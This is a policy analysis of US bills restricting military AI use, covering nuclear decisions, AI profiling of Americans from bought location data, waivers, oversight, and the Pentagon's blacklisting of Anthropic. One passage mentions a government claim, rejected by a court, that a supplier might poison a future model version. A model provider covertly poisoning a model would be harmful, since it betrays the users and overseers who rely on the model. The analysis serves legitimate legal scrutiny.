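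Gillibrand's bill adds a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets, which the committee left out. The argument for the ban is that a president facing an attack would have only minutes to decide and would probably choose from plans that others had prepared. Software that had picked the targets in those plans would already have shaped the decision. The argument against it is that planners can prepare target lists long before a war and take their time checking the software's work, which is much safer than relying on it in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes possible benefits from AI in operational planning and maintenance but calls for meaningful human control over nuclear decision-making. A rule that let AI compare options but required people to choose the targets would fit both aims fairly well.

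None of the launch clauses addresses bad advice from AI. Suppose an AI warning system mistakes a harmless event for 200 incoming missiles, and the president believes the warning and orders a launch. Neither Slotkin's bill nor Coons and Reed's would stop the launch, because a human made the decision and humans can carry it out. Gillibrand's ban would apply only if AI had also chosen the targets, though her bill would let the Secretary of Defense require extra testing of the warning system and a person accountable for it.

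HALO comes closest, because Schiff borrowed the language of the 2022 review. It forbids using AI to remove a human from the chain of actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", and a missile warning is clearly one of those actions. But an officer who only reads the warning off a screen and passes it on would satisfy that rule. For the officer to catch a false warning, the law would also have to require an independent way to check whether the missiles are real.

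## Domestic surveillance and intelligence uses

Anthropic's other restriction was a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave assurances that it obeys the law and that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance, but an agency could keep either promise while breaking the other. Tapping one person's phone without a legally required warrant is illegal, but it is not mass surveillance. If an agency buys records of a million people's movements and uses a model to identify them all, it is conducting mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, and that may be legal.

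Using AI to analyse purchased data about Americans may be legal because American privacy law mostly controls how the government gets information, and much less how it analyses that information afterwards. Senator Slotkin's office lists the existing protections as the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the National Security Act. These protect people from unreasonable searches and from monitoring based solely on their speech or associations. They do much less to restrain an agency that buys commercially available data and has a reason for wanting it besides people's speech or associations.

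### Profiling the people near a naval base

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office hears a rumour that someone plans to sabotage a naval base in the United States. Peace activists protest outside the gate every Saturday, and the office wants to know who they are. It buys a month of location records for the 10,000 phones that passed near the base. It then uses an AI model to match the phones to names, read the owners' public posts and write a profile of each person.

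The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to get someone's past movements from their phone company. That case was about forcing a company to hand over records, but data brokers willingly sell locations they collect from ordinary phone apps. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy such data.

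The Pentagon's rules don't require one either. A 2016 manual lets its intelligence components collect information about Americans only for an authorised mission and only in certain categories. One category is "publicly available" information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can buy. That can include a record of where someone slept last month, which few people would call public. The manual does call for extra safeguards when a collection contains a lot of sensitive information about Americans. Hegseth could rewrite Directive 3000.09 alone, but the attorney general has to approve any changes to these rules. AI makes little difference to the purchase itself, since agencies were buying data like this years ago.

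AI makes it much faster to identify the owners of phones in location data. The records identify each phone by an advertising number, but a phone that spends every night at one house probably belongs to somebody who lives there. No general rule requires a warrant for working this out. A government office that has the locations of 10,000 phones every 15 minutes for 30 days has 28.8 million records. If an analyst needs half an hour to identify each owner and read their posts, the job takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A hundred copies of a model, each spending one minute per person, would finish in under two hours. The time this work took used to protect almost everyone the government had no particular reason to investigate, but no law ever guaranteed that protection.

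The Fourth Amendment gives people little protection for what they post publicly. The manual forbids the office to collect information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as protest. But the office can point to the sabotage rumour to show that monitoring the protest is not its sole purpose. A model can connect an anonymous account to a named person by comparing where the account's photographs were taken with where that person's phone was.

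The finished profile might give someone's home, employer, church, politics and friends, with a score for how likely they are to be the saboteur. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records that an agency looks up by name, and generally bars records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. It has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. It also fits this case badly because much of the profile was inferred by the model rather than collected, and some of it will be wrong. If the model matches 2% of the phones to the wrong owner, 200 people will have a stranger's movements in their files.

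Suppose one profile shows that a protester writes to a journalist in another country. Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a warrant for each target. The collection includes messages that Americans send to those targets. If the journalist is a target, an NSA analyst could search the collection for the protester's email address without a warrant, provided the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. A model could suggest thousands of such searches and draft a plausible reason for each. The statute defines a query as the use of search terms, so it is unclear whether a model makes a query when it scans the collection and reports patterns.

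A careful lawyer could defend most of this as lawful. A contract for "any lawful use" would then permit it.

### Why the agencies want to keep these powers

The agencies have reasonable arguments. Companies buy location records to choose shop sites and sell advertising, and it would be odd if a hedge fund could see who visits a naval base while the officers guarding it could not. Warrants can also come too late, because a judge needs probable cause and an office that has heard only a rumour may need the data to check it. Analysts looking for foreign spies often can't tell whether a phone belongs to an American until they have examined its records.

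Officials argue that they run many Section 702 searches for Americans to find victims, such as a company that foreign hackers have broken into. A warrant rule fits these searches badly because the victim isn't suspected of anything. Exceptions for emergencies and consent would solve much of this problem, but not all of it, because officials can't ask for consent without revealing that they know about the attack.

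AI might make surveillance less intrusive if agencies chose to use it to discard Americans' data before any analyst saw it.

The case is weakest for buying bulk data on people in the United States who have no foreign connection. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its staff had searched location data from American phones only five times in two and a half years. That is evidence of restraint, but it also suggests that asking a judge each time would have added very little work for the agency.

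### What is left of the Coons-Reed ban

Coons and Reed's bill would forbid the Secretary of Defense to use AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people reasonably believed to be in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. The ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so the office at the naval base could not defend its profiles by saying it had bought the records. But the bill exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so it may be no stricter than current law.

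The Pentagon could read those words as permitting anything that is otherwise legal. On that reading, the office would not need a warrant, because it bought and analysed its data legally. The ban on warrantless profiling would then forbid only what other laws already forbid.

A civil liberties lawyer would answer that the exception covers only activities that another law specifically provides for, such as watching a suspected spy under a FISA court order. No statute provides for profiling people from bought location records, so the office would still need a warrant. Courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect, and the Pentagon's reading leaves the warrant requirement with no effect.

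The principle that no words in a statute should be redundant also helps the Pentagon. The list of bans opens with "Except as may be provided in another statute", which already covers FISA. If the closing words covered only other statutes, they would be redundant, so the Pentagon could argue that they must also cover executive orders and its own intelligence rules. The civil liberties reading makes better sense of the clause as a whole, but the Pentagon would interpret the clause first, perhaps in a classified opinion.

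Coons and Reed may have wanted to protect ordinary security work, because without any exception, guards might need a warrant to follow an intruder across a base with AI cameras. But an exception for protecting bases would have solved that problem. If the senators replaced the last eleven words with a short list of permitted activities, the clause would do roughly what it appears to do.

The bill's privacy assessments would not stop the office either, because the bill attaches no consequence to a bad assessment. The office might not need to do one, since the bill exempts systems that are not weapons from this requirement, though not from the ban.

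This matters more because the Senate committee's NDAA text mostly follows Coons and Reed's bill, and the NDAA is one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Liang found the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The relevant section has the same title as Coons and Reed's main section, and if it keeps the same closing exception, it may add very little to current law.

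### The stricter clauses

Slotkin's bill forbids the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. The office has a reason to look for a saboteur but no reason to suspect each of 10,000 phone owners, so the bill should make its profiles illegal. But the word "legal" is weak, because the Pentagon might argue that its authority to collect public information is a legal basis for profiling each person. The word "individualized" counts against that argument, though requiring "individualized suspicion" would have ruled it out. The bill also doesn't require the office to convince a judge.

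Senator Slotkin's clause also bars using AI "solely" to monitor protected activities, but that sentence mostly repeats the Pentagon's manual and would fail here for the same reason. Her office describes the bill as "clearly and explicitly" prohibiting the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, though the bill does not mention it. In one way the bill is broader than a ban on mass surveillance, because it would also protect a single person.

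Senator Gillibrand's text describes profiling much more precisely. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to match an American's identity across datasets, map their habits or associations, give them a risk score or keep a dossier on them. That covers nearly everything the office that bought the records did with them. The text also addresses the problem of inference, because it restricts analysis as well as collection.

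Senator Gillibrand's office calls the bill's exceptions narrow, but one of them could cover the naval base. It would let the Pentagon use AI for force protection or counterintelligence to identify or assess a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". A rumour probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a credible tip about a particular plot might. Because the exception depends on the threat rather than the person, officials at the base could then argue that they need to profile the whole crowd to find one saboteur. The bill would at least require a senior official to approve this kind of AI system in writing before the military deployed it.

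A separate rule in Gillibrand's bill would bar the use of AI on bought or public data for the "primary purpose" of getting around other legal protections. That purpose would be hard to prove against an office that says it was protecting a base. Her main ban also covers only "United States persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, so it would not protect a foreign student at the protest, though Slotkin's bill would.

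On paper, Schiff's HALO Act goes furthest. It forbids any use of AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking or inferring the location of anyone in the United States, even using data from brokers, unless a court order authorises it or the Constitution or federal law requires it. OpenAI's contract bars only intentional surveillance. Because HALO also covers outcomes, an office that tracked protesters while looking for a saboteur could not defend itself by saying it did so by accident.

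HALO also forbids using AI to infer anyone's religion, ethnicity or political identity. This ban would protect the protesters, but it has no geographical limit. The Pentagon could fairly object that it would also stop an analyst from using AI to work out the politics of a foreign militia's commander.

HALO's biggest problem is that its exemption for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons also applies to the surveillance section. A model that profiles people isn't a weapon, and if it analyzes data from 10,000 phones on its own, it is arguably autonomous. Schiff almost certainly didn't intend this, because the same section expressly covers intelligence analysis and logistics, which seldom involve weapons. A court might therefore read the exemption narrowly. But the Pentagon could use it to avoid the strictest surveillance rules in any of these bills, and its argument would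 be strongest for the most capable AI agents. Schiff could fix this by removing the surveillance section from the list of rules that exempt systems don't have to follow.

| Text | Whom it protects | What might permit the profiles | Reach beyond the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slotkin** | People in the US | An "individualized, articulable legal basis" | None |
| **Gillibrand** | US persons in the US | A specific, credible threat to a base | None |
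| **HALO** | Anyone in the US, for location tracking | A court order, or the exemption for systems that aren't weapons | Agencies that receive Pentagon data or AI |
| **Coons-Reed** | People reasonably believed to be in the US | A warrant, or perhaps any lawful authority | None |
| **Senate NDAA** | Largely follows Coons-Reed | The same, if it keeps the closing exception | None reported |

### The agencies these bills leave out

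A rule for the Department of Defense covers much of American intelligence, because the department includes the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies that run spy satellites. It does not cover the CIA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Of these, the CIA is the least concern for domestic surveillance, because longstanding rules restrict its work inside the country, but domestic investigations are a large part of what the FBI and Homeland Security do.

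These agencies are also acquiring better AI. Basumallik and colleagues note that Trump's June memorandum told Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Even if Congress passed Slotkin's bill, the FBI could buy the same location records and give them to the same model. The FBI might then send the Pentagon the resulting list of names, and an officer who read it would arguably not be using AI to profile anyone.

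HALO tries to prevent this. Its prohibitions apply when the Pentagon takes part in joint task forces and "fusion centers", where agencies pool information, no matter which agency is in charge. If the Pentagon shares an AI system, or data or analysis derived from one, the agency that receives it must obey the same rules. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) also stresses that the bill covers support to other federal agencies. The Pentagon therefore could not build the profiles for Homeland Security, but Homeland Security could still build them itself with its own model and data.

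### Laws that could reach the other agencies

Congress can regulate all of the intelligence agencies through the yearly intelligence authorization bill. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a rule that would bar Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis from collecting intelligence or information on US persons and require its work to have a connection to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The office could not collect data to profile Americans, whether or not its software counted as AI. But it is a small part of Homeland Security, and the rule would not bind the immigration and border agencies.

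Other sections of the bill would narrow the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and limit the National Counterterrorism Center's domestic work. These changes would push intelligence agencies towards foreign threats, but would do little to restrict an FBI agent who investigates the sabotage rumour as an ordinary crime.

The bill's sections on AI are weaker. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Director of National Intelligence would have to report novel uses of AI to Congress before agencies deployed them, and issue guidance on AI agents. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer would also review whether the agencies adequately control what AI agents can access. That review could be useful, because an agent with access to five databases can combine them even if no one planned for it to. But a report to Congress doesn't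 stop an agency from profiling people, and the committee describes no warrant requirement for bought data.

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran only until April 2026, which gave Congress another opportunity within weeks of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The main reform proposal is a warrant requirement for searches for Americans' communications, which would bind the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. A version with exceptions for emergencies and consent failed in the House in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212. In the example, such a rule would protect the protester who wrote to a foreign journalist, but not the other 9,999 people, whose profiles came from bought records and public posts.

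The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location records and other personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

A law of this kind would have stopped the office before it had any records to analyse, whichever agency it belonged to and whatever software it used. It would not cover what people publish for free, so the office could still build thinner profiles from public posts. To prevent that, Congress would also need to pass a limit on analysis, like Gillibrand's, that applied to every agency.

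## Exceptions, waivers and enforcement

If Congress passes one of these bills, a Secretary of Defense who wants to do something it forbids could use a waiver, argue that an exception applies, or break the law and try to keep it secret. Whether the law restrains the secretary then depends on who would find out and what they could do about it.

### Who could detect a breach, and who could stop it

The simplest kind of limit is a flat prohibition, like Senator Gillibrand's ban on most autonomous weapons. The main advantage of a prohibition is that people inside the Pentagon can recognise a breach. A lawyer can usually tell whether a weapon picks its own targets, even when it is hard to tell whether the weapon allows "appropriate" human judgment.

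But that lawyer works for the secretary, and people outside the Pentagon have few ways to intervene. The bills from Slotkin, Gillibrand, Schiff, and Coons and Reed contain no penalties and give no one a new right to sue. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, González asked what the point would be if violators got only "a slap on the wrist". Military courts can already punish soldiers who disobey regulations, but commanders usually decide whom to charge, so the threat of prosecution is weak when the order came from the top of the chain of command.

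Courts would seldom help, because people who sue must show that the breach harmed them personally. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their own messages. The protesters outside the naval base in the earlier example would have the same problem, because the proof that a model had profiled them would be in secret files. Foreign victims of an air strike would probably do worse, because federal courts generally refuse to review military targeting. Members of Congress can't easily sue either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members could not sue over a new law that they said had weakened their votes.

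A required review can stop a weapon before anyone uses it, which a lawsuit rarely can. But Coons and Reed's bill requires approval from only one senior official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, while current policy, Directive 3000.09, requires it from three. The under secretary must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding a weapon, but doesn't need the vice chairman's agreement. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations against Anthropic's restrictions, holds the post. He could also waive an updated legal review for more than a year because of a "real-world conflict" or a "compelling national interest", without having to notify Congress.

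HALO keeps three reviewers. Gillibrand's bill requires written approval for risky uses of AI from someone of at least Michael's rank. González thought this made the law pointless, since Michael himself could sign. Liang, however, approved of making the Pentagon justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. Both are partly right, because a review forces officials to write down their reasons but won't stop a department whose leaders all want the weapon.

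Congress could instead forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a particular use of AI, as the 2023 nuclear bill would have done. Contracting officers, accountants and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could then notice a breach. Officials who knowingly spend money without legal authority can commit a crime, though prosecutions are almost unheard of. A spending ban works better for missiles than for software, because the Pentagon has to pay for every missile, but an analyst can run a model on a new database for almost nothing.

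Notifying Congress does not by itself stop the military from using an AI system. A committee that objects can hold hearings, try to cut next year's budget or propose a new law, but the president can veto the law, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Gillibrand's bill at least gives committees time to object by requiring notice 15 days before the military first uses a category of high-risk AI, though in extraordinary circumstances notice can come up to 48 hours afterwards. Because the notice covers a category, the committees might never be told about a second targeting system of the same kind.

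Records also help only the people who can get them. The Pentagon would keep the logs that several bills require, and its own investigators would usually see them first. HALO goes further by requiring a report to Congress every six months, describing any serious incident in which AI contributed to civilian deaths. The Pentagon would write that report too, but a committee that knew about an incident could ask for the logs.

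### Comparing the ways out

| Bill | Who can allow an exception | What Congress hears | If Congress does nothing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slotkin** | The secretary, in person | A certification, within 5 days after the waiver | The waiver stands | Up to a year, renewable |
| **Gillibrand** | Congress, by a law naming the weapon | A formal request, before fielding | The weapon stays banned | 3 years, renewable |
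| **HALO** | Nobody, but the bill lists exemptions | Six-monthly reports on weapons that don't comply | The exemptions apply | No limit |
| **Coons-Reed**, for unmonitored weapons | The secretary, unless a committee objects | A notice, 30 days before | The weapon becomes exempt | No limit |

Slotkin's waiver covers only her rules on autonomous weapons, so the secretary could not use it to waive the nuclear or surveillance bans. The secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon is no more likely than trained operators, under equivalent conditions, to do something its commander did not intend. This is much more demanding than the directive's waiver, which requires only "urgent military need".

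If trained operators make such a mistake in 2% of attacks, a weapon with the same error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing 149 tests without an error, so 149 clean tests would be decent evidence that the weapon is at least as good as the operators. Twenty clean tests would show very little, because even a weapon that was wrong 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing all 20. Slotkin's bill sets no minimum number of tests and no level of confidence, so a careless secretary could certify a weapon after 20. Good data are also least likely to exist in an emergency, since the weapon may be new and the enemy's jamming unfamiliar. A careful secretary might therefore be unable to use the waiver when troops needed it most.

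Critics and supporters disagree about how much these waivers matter. Klare called the exceptions in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills "very strict" because senior officials would have to give credible explanations. He conceded, though, that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, said national security bills often include waivers, but he preferred to require Congress to vote to approve each weapon system that could kill civilians with hardly any human involvement.

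Gillibrand's bill bans weapons outside its listed exceptions unless Congress passes a resolution of approval. The Armed Services Committee in each house gets 20 days to consider the resolution, which then goes forward automatically. The Senate can debate it for no more than ten hours, so a minority can't block it with a filibuster.

The argument against a rule this rigid is that it could get soldiers killed. Suppose an enemy learns to jam every supervised drone a unit has, and engineers build an autonomous replacement in a week. Slotkin's bill would let the secretary allow it that day if the test results were good enough, but under Gillibrand's the unit might wait a month or more for Congress to vote. Gillibrand's bill allows late notice in an emergency but has no emergency procedure for approving a banned weapon. She could meet most of this objection by letting the secretary approve such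 a weapon for 60 days and requiring Congress to approve any extension. Slotkin told NOTUS she wanted limits that were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial" (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

HALO looks stricter than it is because it has no waiver. Its exemptions could free surveillance models and other AI from its bans. Unarmed platforms are exempt, so the Pentagon could argue that an unarmed drone may use AI to follow protesters home, despite the ban on tracking people's locations. Missile-warning software isn't a weapon, so if it counts as autonomous, it might escape the rule that keeps a human in the chain informing the president. Coons and Reed avoided this mistake because their exceptions don't apply to their bans. HALO is better on testing, because its exempt weapons must still be tested if they use AI to choose or engage targets, while Coons and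 Reed's exempt weapons don't have to be.

HALO also contains the strongest order in any of these bills. Within about a year of enactment, the secretary would have to check the AI weapons already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any he could not attest were compliant. But under the same clause, he must send Congress a plan that includes any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation". These instructions conflict, and Pentagon lawyers would presumably prefer the one that allows continued use.

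### A weapon that nobody watches

Coons and Reed's bill exempts ten categories from its rules on oversight and review, including mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. The tenth category is weapons that no human continuously monitors. For a weapon to qualify, the secretary must review it, find it "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than approved alternatives that people do supervise, and notify the congressional defence committees. The weapon is exempt if none of the committees objects within 30 days.

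Suppose the Navy wants an underwater drone to patrol a strait and sink enemy submarines. Radio barely travels through seawater, so nobody can monitor the drone continuously while it is deep. A supervised version would have to keep surfacing to report, which would make it easier to find and destroy. The unmonitored drone is probably more reliable, but it might be safer for American sailors and more dangerous for the crew of a neutral submarine. The bill doesn't define "safer", so the answer depends on whose safety the secretary considers. The bill also doesn't cover cases where the Navy has no approved supervised drone for comparison, so the secretary might argue that the new weapon qualifies by default.

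A reasonable argument for an exception like this is that forcing the military to use a supervised weapon could kill more people if an unmonitored one actually makes fewer mistakes.

The exemption removes too many safeguards. The drone would no longer need a way for operators to switch it off, a new review every three years, or the testing office's checks. The secretary would also not have to come back to Congress after a software update, which Slotkin's bill would require if the update substantially changed the weapon. The bill's ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply, but the Pentagon could argue that choosing the strait met that requirement.

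### Why one committee probably can't say no

Any one of four committees, Armed Services and Appropriations in each house, could object on its own. That power is probably unconstitutional under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*.

Congress had let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation, but either house could overrule the suspension. The attorney general suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, and the House voted to overrule it. The Court held that an action by Congress is legislative if it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress, including executive officials. The Constitution allows Congress to legislate only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The House's veto was void because it met neither requirement.

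A committee is only part of one house, so its objection is even harder to defend than a one-house veto. The objection stops the secretary from fielding an exempt weapon that he was otherwise on the way to fielding. Coons and Reed could answer that the committee merely leaves in place the monitoring rule that Congress passed and the president signed, but the House could have said much the same in Chadha's case, where its veto left in place the deportation that immigration law already required.

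If a court struck out only the right to object, the secretary would still have to review the weapon, find it safer, notify the committees and perhaps wait 30 days. Congress could use that time to pass a law against the weapon, though it would probably need to override a presidential veto. If the court struck out the whole clause about objections, the waiting period would disappear too, and the secretary could field the weapon immediately after sending the notice. If the court struck out the entire exemption, on the ground that Congress would never have granted it without the right to object, unmonitored weapons would have to follow the ordinary rules.

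In *Chadha* the Court struck down the legislative veto and left the attorney general's power intact. Courts usually try to save what they can of a statute, so the Pentagon would probably keep the exemption and lose the check on it. This isn't certain, because the immigration law in that case had a clause that preserved the rest if one part was struck down, and Coons and Reed's bill has none.

A court might never decide the matter, because it is hard to think of anyone who could sue if the secretary declared the committee's objection void and fielded the drone. Presidents have often signed laws containing committee vetoes while announcing that they would treat the vetoes as requests for notice. Agencies have often respected the committees' wishes anyway, since the same committees control their budgets. That informal pressure would remain despite *Chadha*, but it would be weakest against a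 secretary willing to fight Congress.

Gillibrand's approach avoids the constitutional problem because her resolution of approval is a law, passed by both houses and signed by the president. If the Senate committee's NDAA text includes Coons and Reed's tenth exception, Congress could remove the problem by requiring this kind of resolution instead.

### A testing office with less money

Several of these rules depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 so that the people buying weapons would not be the only ones to judge them. Coons and Reed would have the director ensure that AI weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and check them for new behaviour after updates. HALO would have the director approve test plans and keep a central record of failures. It would also require a cybersecurity test of every covered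 weapon each quarter, or 200 tests a year for 50 weapons.

While senators were drafting these duties, the office's proposed budget fell by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Testing would continue because the armed services carry out most weapons tests themselves, but the office would have fewer people to notice when a test was too easy. If the number of systems to check doubled while the budget fell by two-thirds, the office would have one-sixth as much money per system.

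An overloaded office could delay new weapons or lead the Pentagon to field them without proper checks. Coons and Reed's bill makes fielding without proper checks more likely. The under secretary must verify that testing plans exist before development starts, but the checks required before fielding don't include whether operational tests were completed. HALO and Gillibrand's bill both require testing before the military fields most of the weapons they cover. Under those bills, a shortage of testers would delay weapons but give the Pentagon a reason to hire more testers.

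### What contractors and their employees can tell Congress

If the Pentagon won't answer a committee's questions, the committee can ask the Pentagon's suppliers. For example, it could ask OpenAI or Google for the contracts that Senator Warren requested from Hegseth. On 20 November 2026, Trump made this harder with Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*.

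The order requires contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency immediately about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, including any already received. If the White House or the agency considers communications covered by executive privilege, which lets a president keep some internal discussions confidential, contractors must follow instructions to withhold them. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from future work. The order also covers subcontractors. CBS News reported in *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* that it affects tens of thousands of businesses.

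The administration argues that agencies will share less of their sensitive information with contractors if it might reach Congress without the agencies' knowledge. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Protects the Executive's Privileges and Enhances Efficiencies* (2026) presents the order as a defence against "congressional overreach". The concern about sharing information has some merit for military plans, but congressional committees routinely handle classified information. An email about how to negotiate a contract is also much easier to call a confidential discussion than the signed contract itself.

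Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Even if she is right, the order could work as a threat, because a supplier that has seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic may not want to be the one to test it in court. Refusing Congress is risky too, because ignoring a subpoena can be a crime. But Congress is slow to enforce its subpoenas. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

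The order does not remove legal protection for individual whistleblowers. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that companies working for the Pentagon may not punish employees for telling members of Congress about a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An employee fired for this can complain to the inspector general and later sue for reinstatement and back pay. As Tillipman pointed out, the law does not protect the company from losing its contract for answering Congress.

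The protection also excludes the intelligence agencies, where much of the surveillance described earlier would take place. Employees there depend on separate and generally weaker rules. HALO requires the secretary to update whistleblower protections for people who work with AI, but only as he "considers appropriate". It also provides confidentiality, except for "significant misconduct, including violations of law". Read literally, that exception could expose someone who reports that the Pentagon has broken the law, though Schiff probably meant that whistleblowers can't hide their own crimes.

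Employees can report only what they can see. Anthropic's staff could not read the military's prompts, so they would have had little to report. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers might notice if an office began profiling protesters. Such profiling might be legal at present, so an engineer who reported it would have to argue that it was dangerous or an abuse of the contract. If Congress clearly banned it, the engineer would be reporting a violation of law, which the whistleblower statute covers.

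## Whether companies that refuse a use should be protected by law

A company that refuses to let the military use its product in a certain way has no equivalent of the whistleblower statute that an engineer can rely on when reporting a violation of law to Congress. Anthropic had to rely on the Constitution and the wording of two procurement laws, and in 2026 it won under one of those laws and lost under the other.

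### Declining to buy, ending a contract and blacklisting

The government's mildest response to a company's refusal is to buy from someone else. It must follow rules on fair competition, but it can generally put a term such as "any lawful use" in a contract and turn away bidders who won't accept it. Anthropic didn't dispute this.

Ending an existing contract is harsher, but most federal contracts let the government do so at any time. It pays for work already done, though usually not for the supplier's expected future profit. The First Amendment can limit this power. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who voted to end his contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment can protect a contractor in his position, although judges must weigh his speech against the government's interests as a customer. The ruling does not protect a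 contractor merely because it refuses the customer's terms.

Blacklisting goes further, because the government tells other companies not to use the supplier's product in their government work. Suppose an engineering firm has 1,000 employees who use Claude, and 100 of them work on a Pentagon contract. If the Pentagon only stops buying Claude itself, Anthropic keeps all 1,000 users. If the Pentagon bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, Anthropic loses 100 users and could easily lose the other 900. Mondaq advises contractors that they may still use Claude in unrelated business but should be ready to document the separation. Some will find it easier to drop Claude entirely. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that nobody knows whether the ban covers accounting or personnel software that indirectly supports a contract.

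The government normally blacklists a company through debarment, which gives the company notice and a chance to answer. Two statutes let it act faster when the danger is in the supply of information technology, and Hegseth used both on 3 March. He had earlier posted a ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but government lawyers later conceded in court that no statute allowed it.

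### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from the NDAA for 2011. It lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed amid worries about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment. Any executive agency can use it, and it covers information technology more generally.

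| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause the harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Which court ruled** | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
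| **Result for Anthropic** | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes also required Hegseth to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that section 3252 deals with covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so they had little to do with the danger Congress described. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had listed the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

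By summer the government had dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could attempt that, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the only difference left was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

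The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Emil Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth then told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, without discussing any. These failures were serious because section 3252 doesn't require the usual notice to the supplier, so internal checks are the supplier's main protection. A negotiator who also writes the risk assessment can respond to a stalled negotiation by finding that the supplier is a security risk.

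Lin also found that the designation was retaliation. Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin reasoned that Anthropic's restrictions alone could hardly explain such a sudden loss of trust, because they had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

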